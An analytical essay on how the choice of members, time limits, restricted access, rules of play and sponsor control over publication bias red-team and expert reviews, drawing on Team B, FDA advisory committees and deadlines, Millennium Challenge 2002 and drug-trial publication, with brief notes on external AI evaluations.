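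Team B argued one side, as a lawyer's brief does. That is legitimate in court, where the other side also files a brief, but the A Team was not writing an opposing one. Its analysts had to produce an official estimate that weighed all the possibilities and recorded the agencies' disagreements. So when the teams met, Team B argued for a position against analysts who were defending a compromise.

The members also agreed at the first meeting that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, including that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. The CIA ordered their library of documents after that meeting and expected to complete it five days later. This does not prove that they ignored the evidence, since they were specialists and Graham had dealt with earlier estimates as an intelligence chief. Pipes later denied that the team had reached its conclusions in advance,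 citing its work schedule. But the team's final criticism of the estimate closely resembles the one its members agreed to on the first afternoon.

A panel of like-minded people can debate energetically and still leave out the most important disagreement. On September 8, Graham told Team B that the Soviet Union was building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a "fringe benefit". Vogt disagreed, because he thought Soviet leaders would rather avoid war and wanted forces strong enough to make the United States hesitate. But nobody at the meeting is recorded as defending the official view that Soviet leaders mainly wanted a secure deterrent.

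The schedule left the members little time to find out whether they were wrong. Pipes was to draft the report between September 17 and 24, five weeks after the first meeting, and most members had offered one to three days a week. The team had twelve weeks in all, which it admitted in the report's introduction "clearly was insufficient" for so much material. People who lack the time to work through new evidence rely more on what they already think, so a short schedule makes the choice of members matter more. A loose mandate has the same effect, because the members decide what it means.

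### Publicity without the introduction

By December the team wanted a wider audience for its report. At a meeting on December 2, Pipes read out a memorandum in which Richard Lehman, a CIA official, rejected declassifying it. Pipes planned to appeal to the advisory board, and suggested publishing articles on the same subject without the secret material. Wolfowitz proposed releasing the last part of the report, which he believed contained no secrets. He also feared that opponents would use selective leaks to discredit the team.

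The New York Times published an account on December 26, which said that Team B had turned the official estimate around by 180 degrees. The Senate committee later called that claim incorrect. It also wrote that details had reached the press several times, in "garbled and one-sided form", and that it could not tell who was responsible. Pipes remembered the coverage as almost uniformly hostile, and complained that nobody asked whether his team was right.

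The leaks damaged the team's reputation and its argument. Officials who received the full report could read on its opening page that the team's members held a particular view and had looked for a particular kind of case. Newspaper readers learned of a dispute between two teams, without that disclosure. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute, reprinted excerpts with an approving introduction. Its editors cut the sentence about choosing members for their sombre view, but kept the next one, an assurance of the team's objectivity that begins with "However".

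### The Senate's verdict and the replies

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), approved of the idea of outside review and accepted some of Team B's criticisms. But it found that the team on objectives had been "so structured that the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". It recommended that future panels be broadly representative and that their sponsors supervise them more closely.

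The committee's best evidence came from comparing the three B Teams, which had the same sponsor, ground rules and opponents. The two technical teams and the agencies' analysts learned from each other, and the committee judged the technical teams' contribution constructive. The third team, which covered Soviet objectives, had little give-and-take with the analysts on the main issues. The agencies were partly to blame, because they had sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate critics.

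Comparing the technical teams with the panel on Soviet intentions suggests that membership affected the findings, but it can't isolate that effect. The technical teams dealt with guidance systems and radar, where a measurement can settle an argument. Soviet intentions were harder to determine, and even a balanced panel might have made no progress with the analysts. The committee also did not claim that the technical teams had a balanced membership.

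*The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), an internal CIA review from February 1977, accepted some of Team B's criticisms. The reviewers, who worked for the intelligence agencies' central staff, agreed that earlier estimates had been guilty of "mirror-imaging", which means assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. They also agreed that the agencies had studied Soviet military writings too little. But they complained that Team B's own view of Soviet aims was "asserted, not documented". The team's members were evidently good at finding weak points in someone else's argument but had less reason to look for them in their own.

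Three senators on the subcommittee added separate views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker, and argued that it had intimidated analysts with more balanced opinions. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it was reasonable to choose people who disagreed with them. He added that anyone who dislikes the findings of such a panel will call it unrepresentative. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to judge which side was correct. He thought nobody could assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate.

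Pipes argued similarly in his article that a factual statement is true or false whatever the speaker's motives, and that no sensible person accuses a doctor who diagnoses a fatal illness of wishing the patient harm. But he did not apply this principle to the Senate inquiry, which he attacked because its main drafter, Harold Ford, had recently retired from the CIA and later went back, and because the staff had relied heavily on the agency's account. Pipes and two colleagues saw the draft only after he asked for it in July 1977. The committee then rechecked the record and made changes in response to their comments. His complaint about the choice of drafter was reasonable, and the committee made the same kind of complaint about him.

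Moynihan was right that a team of people who accept the consensus is unlikely to challenge it, but that justifies including critics, not excluding everyone else. Bush could have paired Team B with a second team, as US intelligence later did over the Syrian reactor, and told the second team to see whether there was a good case for a less threatening view. Wallop himself wanted separate, competing teams, each making the best case it could.

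Wallop's point about accuracy is harder to answer, because the purpose of an estimate is to be right. But the officials who received the report in December 1976 could not yet check its forecast of how many bombers the Soviet Union would have in 1984. They could know who had written the forecast and how the sponsor had chosen them. When readers have to act before the outcome is known, the choice of members is one of the few clues they have to a forecast's accuracy. Once the outcome is known, Wallop's test is better.

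### What later became known of Soviet forces

Team B's complaint about the past was well founded. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by the former intelligence analyst and diplomat Raymond Garthoff, shows how far the estimates of the 1960s fell short on intercontinental missiles:

| Year of estimate | Forecast number of Soviet launchers | Actual number |
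|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. Even the Air Force, which usually expected more, put the 1970 figure at no more than 900. The agencies had made the opposite mistake just before, greatly overestimating the Soviet missile force between 1959 and 1961. At a joint meeting of the B Teams on September 9, 1976, one participant argued that underestimates and overestimates came in cycles. If so, the next error might well be an overestimate, and a team of pessimists was poorly suited to notice it. Team B itself acknowledged that the estimates of the previous two years were more realistic.

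Team B's own forecasts did worse. It expected the Soviet Union to have produced perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and thought the Soviets might use them against the United States. The journalist Fareed Zakaria later put the number in 1984 at 235. Part of the gap may be due to Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev's assurance during arms talks in 1979 that production would not exceed 30 a year. But Team B had expected arms agreements to constrain Soviet forces only where the agreements did not interfere with Soviet goals. Garthoff writes that the bomber ended up in regional roles, as the CIA had argued it would.

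Team B's reasoning about submarines was worse than its forecast. The official estimate gave the Soviet Union little chance of being able to find American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B reasonably replied that the probability was not zero. Citing the large Soviet research effort on detecting submarines by means other than sound, it then wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviet navy might already have deployed such systems without the United States noticing. By this reasoning, failing to find a system counts as evidence of the threat, just as finding one would. As far as is publicly known, the Soviet navy never became able to locate enough American missile submarines to threaten the fleet.

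Team B's economic forecast was also wrong. Earlier in 1976 the CIA had doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending, and Team B took the new figure as proof that the armed forces had priority in a "large and expanding" economy. It expected that civilian needs would not compete with military spending in the foreseeable future. Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, had interpreted the figure differently when he briefed President Ford in May. He said that the United States had underestimated Soviet spending and overestimated Soviet efficiency, and that the size of the forces was unchanged. In 1983 the CIA reported that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed after 1976 and that weapons purchases had hardly grown.

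The most important question was whether Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and Team B concluded that they seemed to. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) used documents from Soviet archives to test the American fear of a disarming first strike. It found that US estimates had substantially exaggerated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of their silos. The missile force could not have carried out a successful first strike, and the data strongly suggested that the Soviet Union had relied on retaliation and never tried to acquire a first-strike capability. In interviews covered by the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former officials recalled that the high command understood how devastating a nuclear war would be and had accepted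 a deterrent role for nuclear weapons by the late 1960s.

Retired officers interviewed after the event have reason to present their old plans as defensive, so their accounts call for some caution. Evidence about missiles is also stronger than evidence about motives. The CIA reviewers of 1977, who had no wish to defend Team B, believed that Soviet planners had considered a doctrine of assured retaliation and dropped it in the mid-1960s. Garthoff's overall verdict, as quoted in the Wikipedia article *Team B*, is that virtually all of the team's criticisms "proved to be wrong". That is about right for the team's claims about Soviet weapons, but it goes too far if it includes the charge of mirror-imaging, which the CIA reviewers upheld and Garthoff's own history supports with examples.

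Podvig's findings also complicate the Senate committee's comparison. At the joint meeting in September, Roland Herbst reported that the B Team on missile accuracy believed Soviet guidance instruments were better than the official estimate assumed. After 1976 the estimates generally put the typical miss distance of the first Soviet multiple-warhead missiles at about 400 metres, down from 470. The technical team had persuaded its opponents, but the archives show that the change made the estimates less accurate. The committee could praise the exchange because it had decided not to judge who was correct, and on this point Wallop's objection was sound.

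Team B's members came from one side of the debate, and their errors on bombers, submarines and the economy all made the Soviet threat look larger. This is what we would expect if the choice of members shaped the findings. But Team B was one panel on one subject, and we can't know what different members would have concluded.

### Votes on US drug committees

Drug regulation offers far more cases. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on a medicine, it often puts questions to a committee of outside experts, whose members vote individually and in public. Many of these members have received money from drug companies, and for years the agency published the ties it knew about. Researchers can therefore compare how members with and without ties voted on the same question.

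In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter measured the effect of financial ties on votes, using data on 1,379 committee members and 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She expressed the effect as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a vote for the drug's maker among members with a given tie, divided by the odds among members with no ties.

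| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | *p*-value | Chance of a favourable vote, if an unconnected member's is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to the drug's maker | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| To the maker and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the maker only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

The middle result is compatible with no effect. An expert who works for several rival companies may have no reason to please one of them, or may be someone the whole industry respects. The large effect for advisory boards is less certain than it looks, because few members sat on one company's board without also sitting on a competitor's.

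Financial ties like these need not cause the votes, since companies may seek out experts who already think well of their products. Whether the tie changed an expert's mind matters a great deal when judging that expert's honesty, but much less when choosing a panel, because a tie that predicts votes is useful for selection either way.

The effect on a committee's decision depends on how many members have ties. If seven members vote independently, each with a 50% chance of favouring the drug, the chance of a favourable majority is also 50%. It rises to 53% if one member has a tie only to the maker, and to 60% if that member sits on the maker's advisory board. If all seven have a tie only to the maker, it reaches about 71%, and if all seven sit on its advisory boards, 98%.

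*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Peter Lurie and colleagues, 2006) covers meetings from 2001 to 2004. At nearly three-quarters of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest. Where a committee voted on a particular drug, excluding the people with conflicts would usually have made the margin less favourable to the drug, but it would not have reversed the majority at any of the meetings. A few members who lean one way seldom decide the outcome of a mixed panel unless the others are closely divided.

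Disclosures made at the time of a vote also leave out later rewards. Charles Piller's *Hidden Conflicts?* (2018), an investigation in the journal Science, followed 107 doctors who had voted on drugs that the FDA later approved. Over the next few years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors. A panel whose members have no conflicts to disclose may therefore still include people with a good deal to gain, although Piller's figures do not show that anyone voted in the hope of being paid.

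Rules about members' financial interests would have done little to change Team B, because the board and Bush's staff were looking for people with a known opinion, which financial disclosure forms don't record. To find out how such a panel leans, a reader has to look at what its members had published, where they had worked and whom the sponsor passed over. Team B's report made this research unnecessary by stating the basis of the team's selection on its first page, which few sponsors or panels have done since.

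## How deadlines, access and rules of play limit what a red team can find

A balanced panel with a fair question can still miss a serious problem if it has too little time, sees only part of the evidence, or works under rules that forbid the most damaging moves. A sponsor who sets such limits does not have to influence the members' opinions, because they can truthfully report that they found nothing.

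### What a short search can show

Suppose that a plan has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that a team takes 20 days on average to find such a flaw if it exists. In the simplest model, a team that has not yet found the flaw is equally likely to find it on any given day. The waiting time then follows an exponential distribution, and a review of *t* days finds an existing flaw with probability

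1 − e^(−*t*/20).

If the review finds nothing, the chance that the plan has a flaw anyway is

0.3 × e^(−*t*/20) / (0.7 + 0.3 × e^(−*t*/20)).

| Length of review | Chance of finding an existing flaw | Chance that the review finds nothing | Chance of a flaw after it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 22% | 93% | 25% |
| 20 days | 63% | 81% | 14% |
| 60 days | 95% | 71% | 2% |

Both teams can report that they found no serious problem, but that result hardly changes the estimated chance of a flaw after a five-day review, while after 60 days it nearly rules one out. A sponsor who mainly wants that result has reason to choose the short review, which produces it 93% of the time. A review would have to run for about 42 days without finding a serious problem to bring the chance of a flaw down to 5%.

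Short reviews often do worse in practice than in this model, partly because a new team has to learn how the plan works before it can look for flaws. If learning the plan takes four of its five days, the team will find an existing flaw only 5% of the time, and a clean report leaves the chance of a flaw at 29%. More people can help, since four members who search separately at the same pace do 20 days' work in five.

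The average search time is also hard to know, especially for a new kind of system. A sponsor could estimate it by planting known flaws and timing how long teams take to find them. Without an estimate, readers can still compare the length of the review with the size of the job. Team B admitted that its twelve weeks were too few, and the short testing periods that some AI companies give external evaluators may also be inadequate.

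### Partial access

Extra time cannot make up for evidence that the team never sees. Suppose the team can examine only half of the places where the flaw might be, and the flaw is equally likely to be in either half. Even with unlimited time, the team has only a 50% chance of finding a flaw that exists, and if it finds nothing, there is still an 18% chance that there is one.

The result is worse if the organisation under review knows where the flaw is and chooses what to show. It can withhold the half of the evidence that contains the flaw. The team then finds nothing whether or not there is a flaw, so the chance of one stays at 30%. The organisation may also mislead the team unintentionally. Its staff will hand over what they consider relevant, and the assumption that kept them from seeing the flaw may also lead them to leave out the evidence of it.

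A sponsor can also have good reason to limit access. The Defense Science Board noted that the level of access can be a "control variable" that the sponsor adjusts to suit the question. At the time of the board's study, the Missile Defense Agency had a red team of British citizens only, who tried to learn what they could about the American system from unclassified US sources and any foreign ones, without direct contact with the people responsible for it. The aim was to test what an outsider could discover, which would have been impossible with full access.

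But a team like that can't easily find out whether the system works. To find that out, the agency used red teams that needed to exchange detailed information continuously with the system's owners. The board had the impression that the agency had found this exchange difficult to achieve and sustain, despite good intentions.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The FDA is one of the few organisations that conduct enough similar reviews for anyone to measure how a deadline affects their quality. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to speed up the agency's reviews, and the agency promises to meet target dates. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008) reports that the agency then aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs, though no law required it to meet this target. Average review times fell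 from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared drugs the agency approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and looked for problems after the drugs went on sale.

| Later event | Odds ratio, approval just before a deadline against other times | 95% confidence interval |
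|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs ran into such trouble. Carpenter did not claim that two more months would have prevented any particular case. In CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, he described the deadlines as "stand-ins for pressure" to approve. Janet Woodcock, the agency's head of drugs, replied that the agency would not approve a drug that was not ready and could refuse approval if there was any question about safety.

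The agency also disputed the data. Its staff could not reproduce the study's numbers and found considerable differences, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director, pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

In July 2008, Carpenter conceded some of the errors but stood by the conclusion and said that the agency's own records also contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs that the agency approved close to a deadline, 15% later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the others. The odds ratio is about 3.4, but it is not directly comparable with the original results because it combines several kinds of problem.

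*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that decisions piled up before deadlines and again linked time pressure to later safety problems. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, replied that this analysis contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After the three corrected the data and accounted for those explanations, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli were not neutral, since they had signed the FDA's letter against the original study, but Carpenter had already had to correct his data once.

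*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, which Nardinelli wrote with Begosh, Goldsmith and others, found no significant difference in the rate of black box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This counts against the claim that faster reviews made drugs less safe overall, but it doesn't show whether approvals just before a deadline were worse than other approvals under the same law.

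Both sides agree that decisions cluster before deadlines, but the effect on safety remains unsettled. Drugs that are difficult to review may take until the deadline and also be more likely to cause problems later, in which case the deadline itself might do no harm. The comparison with red teams is also limited, because a regulator with doubts can withhold approval, whereas a red team that reaches its last day usually has to report whatever it has found, even if that is nothing.

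### What Millennium Challenge 2002 was meant to test

The rules of a review can have a more visible effect than its deadline. From July 24 to August 15, 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran an exercise in which the opposing side destroyed much of an American fleet, and the organisers then brought most of the ships back. Congress had required the exercise, which cost $250 million, involved more than 13,500 military personnel and combined live troops at nine sites with 42 linked simulation programs.

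According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the exercise was meant to assess whether a joint task force could carry out "Rapid Decisive Operations" within the decade. This concept for winning wars in weeks instead of months depended on two other ideas. "Effects-based operations" meant combining force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure. "Operational net assessment" meant studying the enemy as a connected system, so that commanders could predict how it would respond.

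The scenario was set in 2007. The American side, Blue, faced Red, a rogue commander who controlled much of a country in the Persian Gulf region. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played Red. General Buck Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, had recruited Van Riper because he was controversial. Before the exercise, Kernan told reporters that it would be "free play" and that Van Riper had a chance to win. Kernan expected some of the ideas being tested to fail but most to work, according to *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

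### The attack on the fleet

Van Riper wrote in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) that Blue then gave Red eight demands and a deadline of July 27. He took the deadline to be the start of an American attack. He had tried twice to open talks. Blue's forces were already in the Gulf and more were arriving, so he decided to strike first.

Blue could intercept electronic communications, so Red sent its most sensitive messages by courier and used flashing lights to direct aircraft on the ground. It then fired missiles from aircraft and commercial ships. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that the attack sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, within 10 minutes.

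The exercise's control group ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the group had worked backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to continue. A retired Navy officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had separately counted many more destroyed ships in the simulation. The simulation then turned out to have a software fault that had prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. The officer recounted without any hits by air-launched missiles, and the total fell by one ship.

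### The moves that the organisers barred

Even before the attack, the organisers had limited what Red could do, and they added more limits afterwards. Van Riper recorded most of the limits, along with the organisers' reasons, and rated how much each would affect the assessment of the concepts.

| Red's intended move | Organisers' decision | Their reason | Effect, in Van Riper's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
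| Attack Blue's forces on their way to the Gulf | Barred before the official start | Blue could not adjust its orders during that period | Moderate |
| Start major attacks at night | Barred | Too few Blue staff and simulation operators to run the exercise around the clock | Significant |
| Shoot down a transport aircraft | Refused | The computer that handled Blue's deployment could not be stopped or changed | Moderate to significant |
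| Use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland | Barred | The move did not fit the rogue commander's character | Significant |
| Defend all four disputed islands | Ordered a surrender on two | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four | Moderate alone, very significant with the other scripted events |

The organisers changed the night rules again on July 28 and 29. Under the last version, only Blue could start combat at night. On July 29 the exercise director also began bypassing Van Riper and giving orders for Red's forces to his chief of staff. The control group sent messages setting out which of Red's air defences would switch on their radars so that Blue could destroy them. If the strikes failed, the control group would turn the defences off. Van Riper gave up command and stayed on as an adviser.

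Some moves that the organisers did allow made little difference. Red carried out nine successful terrorist attacks in Blue's area of operations, but Van Riper saw only one response, a raid against a single person. He complained that the control group never worked out the damage. Later, when Blue could not find the Red commander in the simulation, the organisers scripted his location each day until a planned raid killed him on August 9.

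The two sides also faced different standards for their equipment. Red had to justify in detail each capability it wanted. Blue fired 67 more defensive missiles than it could have owned even if the first 50 had arrived a year ahead of schedule. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusion from the success of Blue's missile defences. He judged that the result had been "preordained" since July 31 at the latest, and that the command could credibly present the event only as a training exercise.

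### The organisers' defence

Kernan and Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, answered the criticism at a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Kernan's main point was that the live part of the exercise had C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours, because real operations needed them. If Red had contaminated a landing zone, a real commander would have waited or landed somewhere else, but the exercise had neither the time nor the alternative training areas. Zenko made a similar case to Jones. About a fifth of the forces were conducting live exercises, which could not have gone ahead realistically with the carrier group sunk in the Gulf.

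Kernan also thought the simulation had made the fleet too easy to hit. Live ships had to stay in training lanes close to the American coast, and the software placed their simulated counterparts equally close to Red's shore. The Navy would normally have kept the ships over the horizon. The command had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because they kept firing at civilian traffic. The rules therefore favoured Red in the attack, though they mostly favoured Blue later. The retired officer's recount had dealt with only one software fault, so it cannot show how many ships would have survived in a realistic position.

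Cash argued that the attack had still taught the command something. He could see both sides' plans and knew the strike was coming. Operational net assessment was supposed to warn Blue's staff, but they did not know about the strike, and Cash said the tool had "obviously" failed. After the exercise, the command held back two of its four main concepts, operational net assessment and effects-based operations, because they needed more work. This is good evidence against the charge that the organisers would have approved everything regardless of what happened.

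Bringing the ships back was reasonable, because the organisers could record the loss and still give thousands of troops the training they had come for. The later interventions are harder to defend. A shortage of aircraft explains the ban on chemical weapons better than it explains the surrender that the control group ordered on two islands because Blue was too weak to attack all four. Kernan himself said he would prefer to test concepts in simulation, where the organisers can stop, go back and try again. The organisers could have reset the live exercise and let Van Riper fight on in a separate simulation.

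The exercise only partly passes the opposite-finding test. It produced unfavourable findings about Blue's headquarters and planning tools, but after July 29 it could not show that a determined enemy would defeat Rapid Decisive Operations, because the organisers were deciding the outcome of the fighting.

### What the official report conceded

Kernan denied at the September briefing that the command had decided anything in advance, though he regretted having used the words "free play". In the 752-page official report, released about a decade later, the command acknowledged that the organisers had eventually constrained the opposing force to the point of scripting the end state, and that this ensured a Blue victory. But it also called the exercise a "major milestone" and, as Jones found, described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". Van Riper's own report stayed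 secret until 2024.

The Defense Science Board understood that the organisers had promised some free play and a record of when and why they restricted it. In 2003 it wrote that the exercise was instead "more demonstration than experiment", with events arranged in a way that ruled out free play. That is a fair description of the fighting after July 29, but it is too harsh on the first few days, when Red surprised Blue's staff and exposed a failure in one of the concepts under test.

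The board also distinguished between a concept, which can fail, and an experiment, which fails "only if nothing is learned". Representatives of Joint Forces Command told the board that red teams should start earlier, before large sums of money, egos and careers depended on a concept. By July 2002 the command had spent more than two years preparing the exercise, and live troops were waiting for the next scheduled event.

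### Reading a report that found nothing

The search example gives readers a way to weigh any report that found no serious problem. If *p* is the initial chance of a flaw and *d* is the chance that the review would have found an existing one, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Too few days, missing evidence and forbidden attacks all reduce *d*, the chance that the team finds an existing flaw. Suppose a team has 60 days and full access, but 40% of the possible flaws would show up only under attacks that the rules forbid. Then *d* drops from 95% to 57%, and the chance of a flaw despite a clean report rises from 2% to 16%.

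A reader should therefore ask how many days the members actually worked, since a three-month review may involve only a few days of each person's time. The reader should also ask what the members requested but were not shown, who selected what they were shown, and which attempts the sponsor refused, stopped or reversed. Van Riper's report is a good model because he gave the reason for most restrictions and admitted that some of them mattered little. If a report omits this information, the reader has no sound basis for assuming that *d* was high.

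These limits weaken a report much less when the team did find a flaw. A team that breaks into a computer network in five days has shown that someone can get in, even if it had time to try little else. But the reader still has to ask whether the rules made success too easy, as they may have when the simulation placed Blue's ships close to an enemy shore with their defences switched off.

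## How control over publication shapes what the public learns

The sponsor already knows a review's findings when it decides whether to release the report. Unless the sponsor releases it, readers cannot check how long the review took or what the reviewers saw. An official who commissioned the review and read the full report can act on it even if it stays secret, but everyone else has to judge from what the sponsor publishes.

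### Forms of release control

A sponsor can choose not to publish a report, as the US government did with the report on a 2024 test of AI systems. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, an article advocating open data, describes an attempt at the FDA to stop the publication of a study. David Graham, an associate director in the agency's drug safety office, had found that the painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of serious heart disease. One of his directors made unfounded allegations of scientific misconduct to the editor of The Lancet, and the study was pulled from the journal at the last minute, though it was published later.

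Delay can do as much harm as suppression if the report comes out after the decision it should have informed. The public waited years for both the official report on Millennium Challenge and Van Riper's criticism of it.

A sponsor can also publish the findings in its own words. Many readers read only the summary, so whoever writes it decides which findings they see. A sponsor with the right to approve the wording can have sentences softened before publication. Unlike a redaction, this leaves no sign for readers that anything was changed.

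Some sponsors release a study's result but hold back its protocol, the plan that researchers write before they start and that readers would need to check the result. In *An Unbiased Scientific Record Should Be Everyone's Agenda*, the editors of a medical journal recall asking for the protocol of a trial paid for by the product's maker. Someone at the company, who was not an author of the paper, asked the editors to sign an agreement not to publish the protocol or show it to reviewers.

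Either side can also leak the report. A leak can defeat suppression, but the leaker chooses which passages to release. Newspaper accounts of Team B left out its admission about how it had been selected. The other side may be unable to respond without revealing secrets.

### Writing for a sponsor who must approve the text

Drug trials provide the best evidence on approval rights. Companies pay for many trials that university doctors carry out, and the protocols often state who may publish the results. Ethics committees keep these protocols on file. *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined Danish protocols from two periods. Two later studies are *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) and *Are investigators' access to trial data and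 rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021).

| Study | Protocols | Limits on the researchers' right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 from Denmark, 1994–95 | 40 (91%) |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 from Denmark, 2004 | 41 (93%) |
| Kasenda and colleagues | 456 from Switzerland, Germany and Canada, 2000–03, all mentioning a publication agreement | 393 (86%) let the company reject or at least review papers |
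| Paludan-Müller and colleagues | 42 from Denmark, 2012–13 | 30 (71%) |

Ten of the 42 trials in the last row had only partial industry support. Of the 32 that companies sponsored fully, 29 (91%) had limits, so the lower figure in that row does not show that companies became less strict.

In 22 of the 44 protocols from 1994–95, the company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. In the sample from 2012–13, the company could delay publication in 21 trials, and in 13 the researchers had to follow its comments. Companies often took part in the writing too. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* covers 69 trials, and in 56 of them the sponsor had a co-author on the paper.

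Readers rarely learn about these terms. None of the published reports from the 1994–95 trials disclosed them. Kasenda and colleagues found 25 papers whose authors suggested they had been free to publish, but 18 of the matching protocols restricted publication.

The protocols show what companies could do but not how often they did it. A company may want to see a paper early only to correct mistakes or file a patent. But a sponsor's right to approve a report can change it even if the sponsor never uses that right, because authors think about the sponsor's reaction while they write.

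Suppose an author can call a flaw "serious" or "an area for improvement", and expects the sponsor to approve the first wording 60% of the time and the second 95% of the time. The author values a published report with the mild wording at 70% of one with the strong wording, and an unpublished report at nothing. The strong wording then has an expected value of 0.60, and the mild wording has one of 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67. The author therefore chooses the mild wording, and the sponsor can truthfully say that it rarely rejects a report.

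A red team author who would call a problem "serious" if the sponsor could only comment on the report may choose a milder word if the sponsor can block publication. This self-censorship is hard to measure because it leaves no rejected draft. It may matter in AI, where some companies have a right to approve what external evaluators publish about their models.

### Publishing one review out of several

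A sponsor can mislead the public without changing a word if it orders several reviews and publishes only a favourable one. Suppose that a plan has a serious flaw, and that each review has a 30% chance of wrongly finding no problem. If the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* reviews finds no problem is

1 − 0.7^*n*.

Suppose readers initially put the chance of a flaw at 30%, and a sound plan always gets a favourable review. The last column shows what they should believe after reading one favourable report, if they know how many reviews the sponsor ordered.

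| Reviews ordered | Chance of a favourable report on a flawed plan | Chance of a flaw after a favourable report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 11% |
| 3 | 66% | 22% |
| 5 | 83% | 26% |
| 10 | 97% | 29% |

Readers who wrongly believe that there was only one review will put the chance of a flaw at 11% in every case. With five reviews the right figure is 26%, so they learn almost nothing from the report. The reviewer who wrote it may have been careful and honest, and may not know about the other four reviews. A sponsor who wants an alarming report can use the same method.

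Reviewers who work from the same documents tend to make the same mistakes, which makes extra reviews less useful to the sponsor. If the reviewers always agreed, the chance of a favourable report on a flawed plan would stay at 30% however many reviews the sponsor ordered. Cost also limits the number of reviews. A sponsor who orders reviews of a flawed plan one at a time, and stops at the first favourable one, will pay for 3.3 on average. The same arithmetic applies to repeating a short test or picking the best of several results within a single review, both of which are much cheaper.

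Scientists call this the file drawer problem. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) traces the term to the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who in 1979 imagined a worst case in which journals contained only the 5% of studies that had found an effect by chance, while the other 95% stayed in researchers' drawers.

### Antidepressant trials in journals and at the FDA

Measuring selective publication requires a list of the studies that were never published. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and four colleagues identified such studies by comparing FDA files with the journals. Companies that want approval for a drug must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA. The files covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

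| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared successful, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's files. The drugs also looked about 32% more effective in the journals than in the files. The files still showed a benefit over placebo, so selective publication had exaggerated a real effect.

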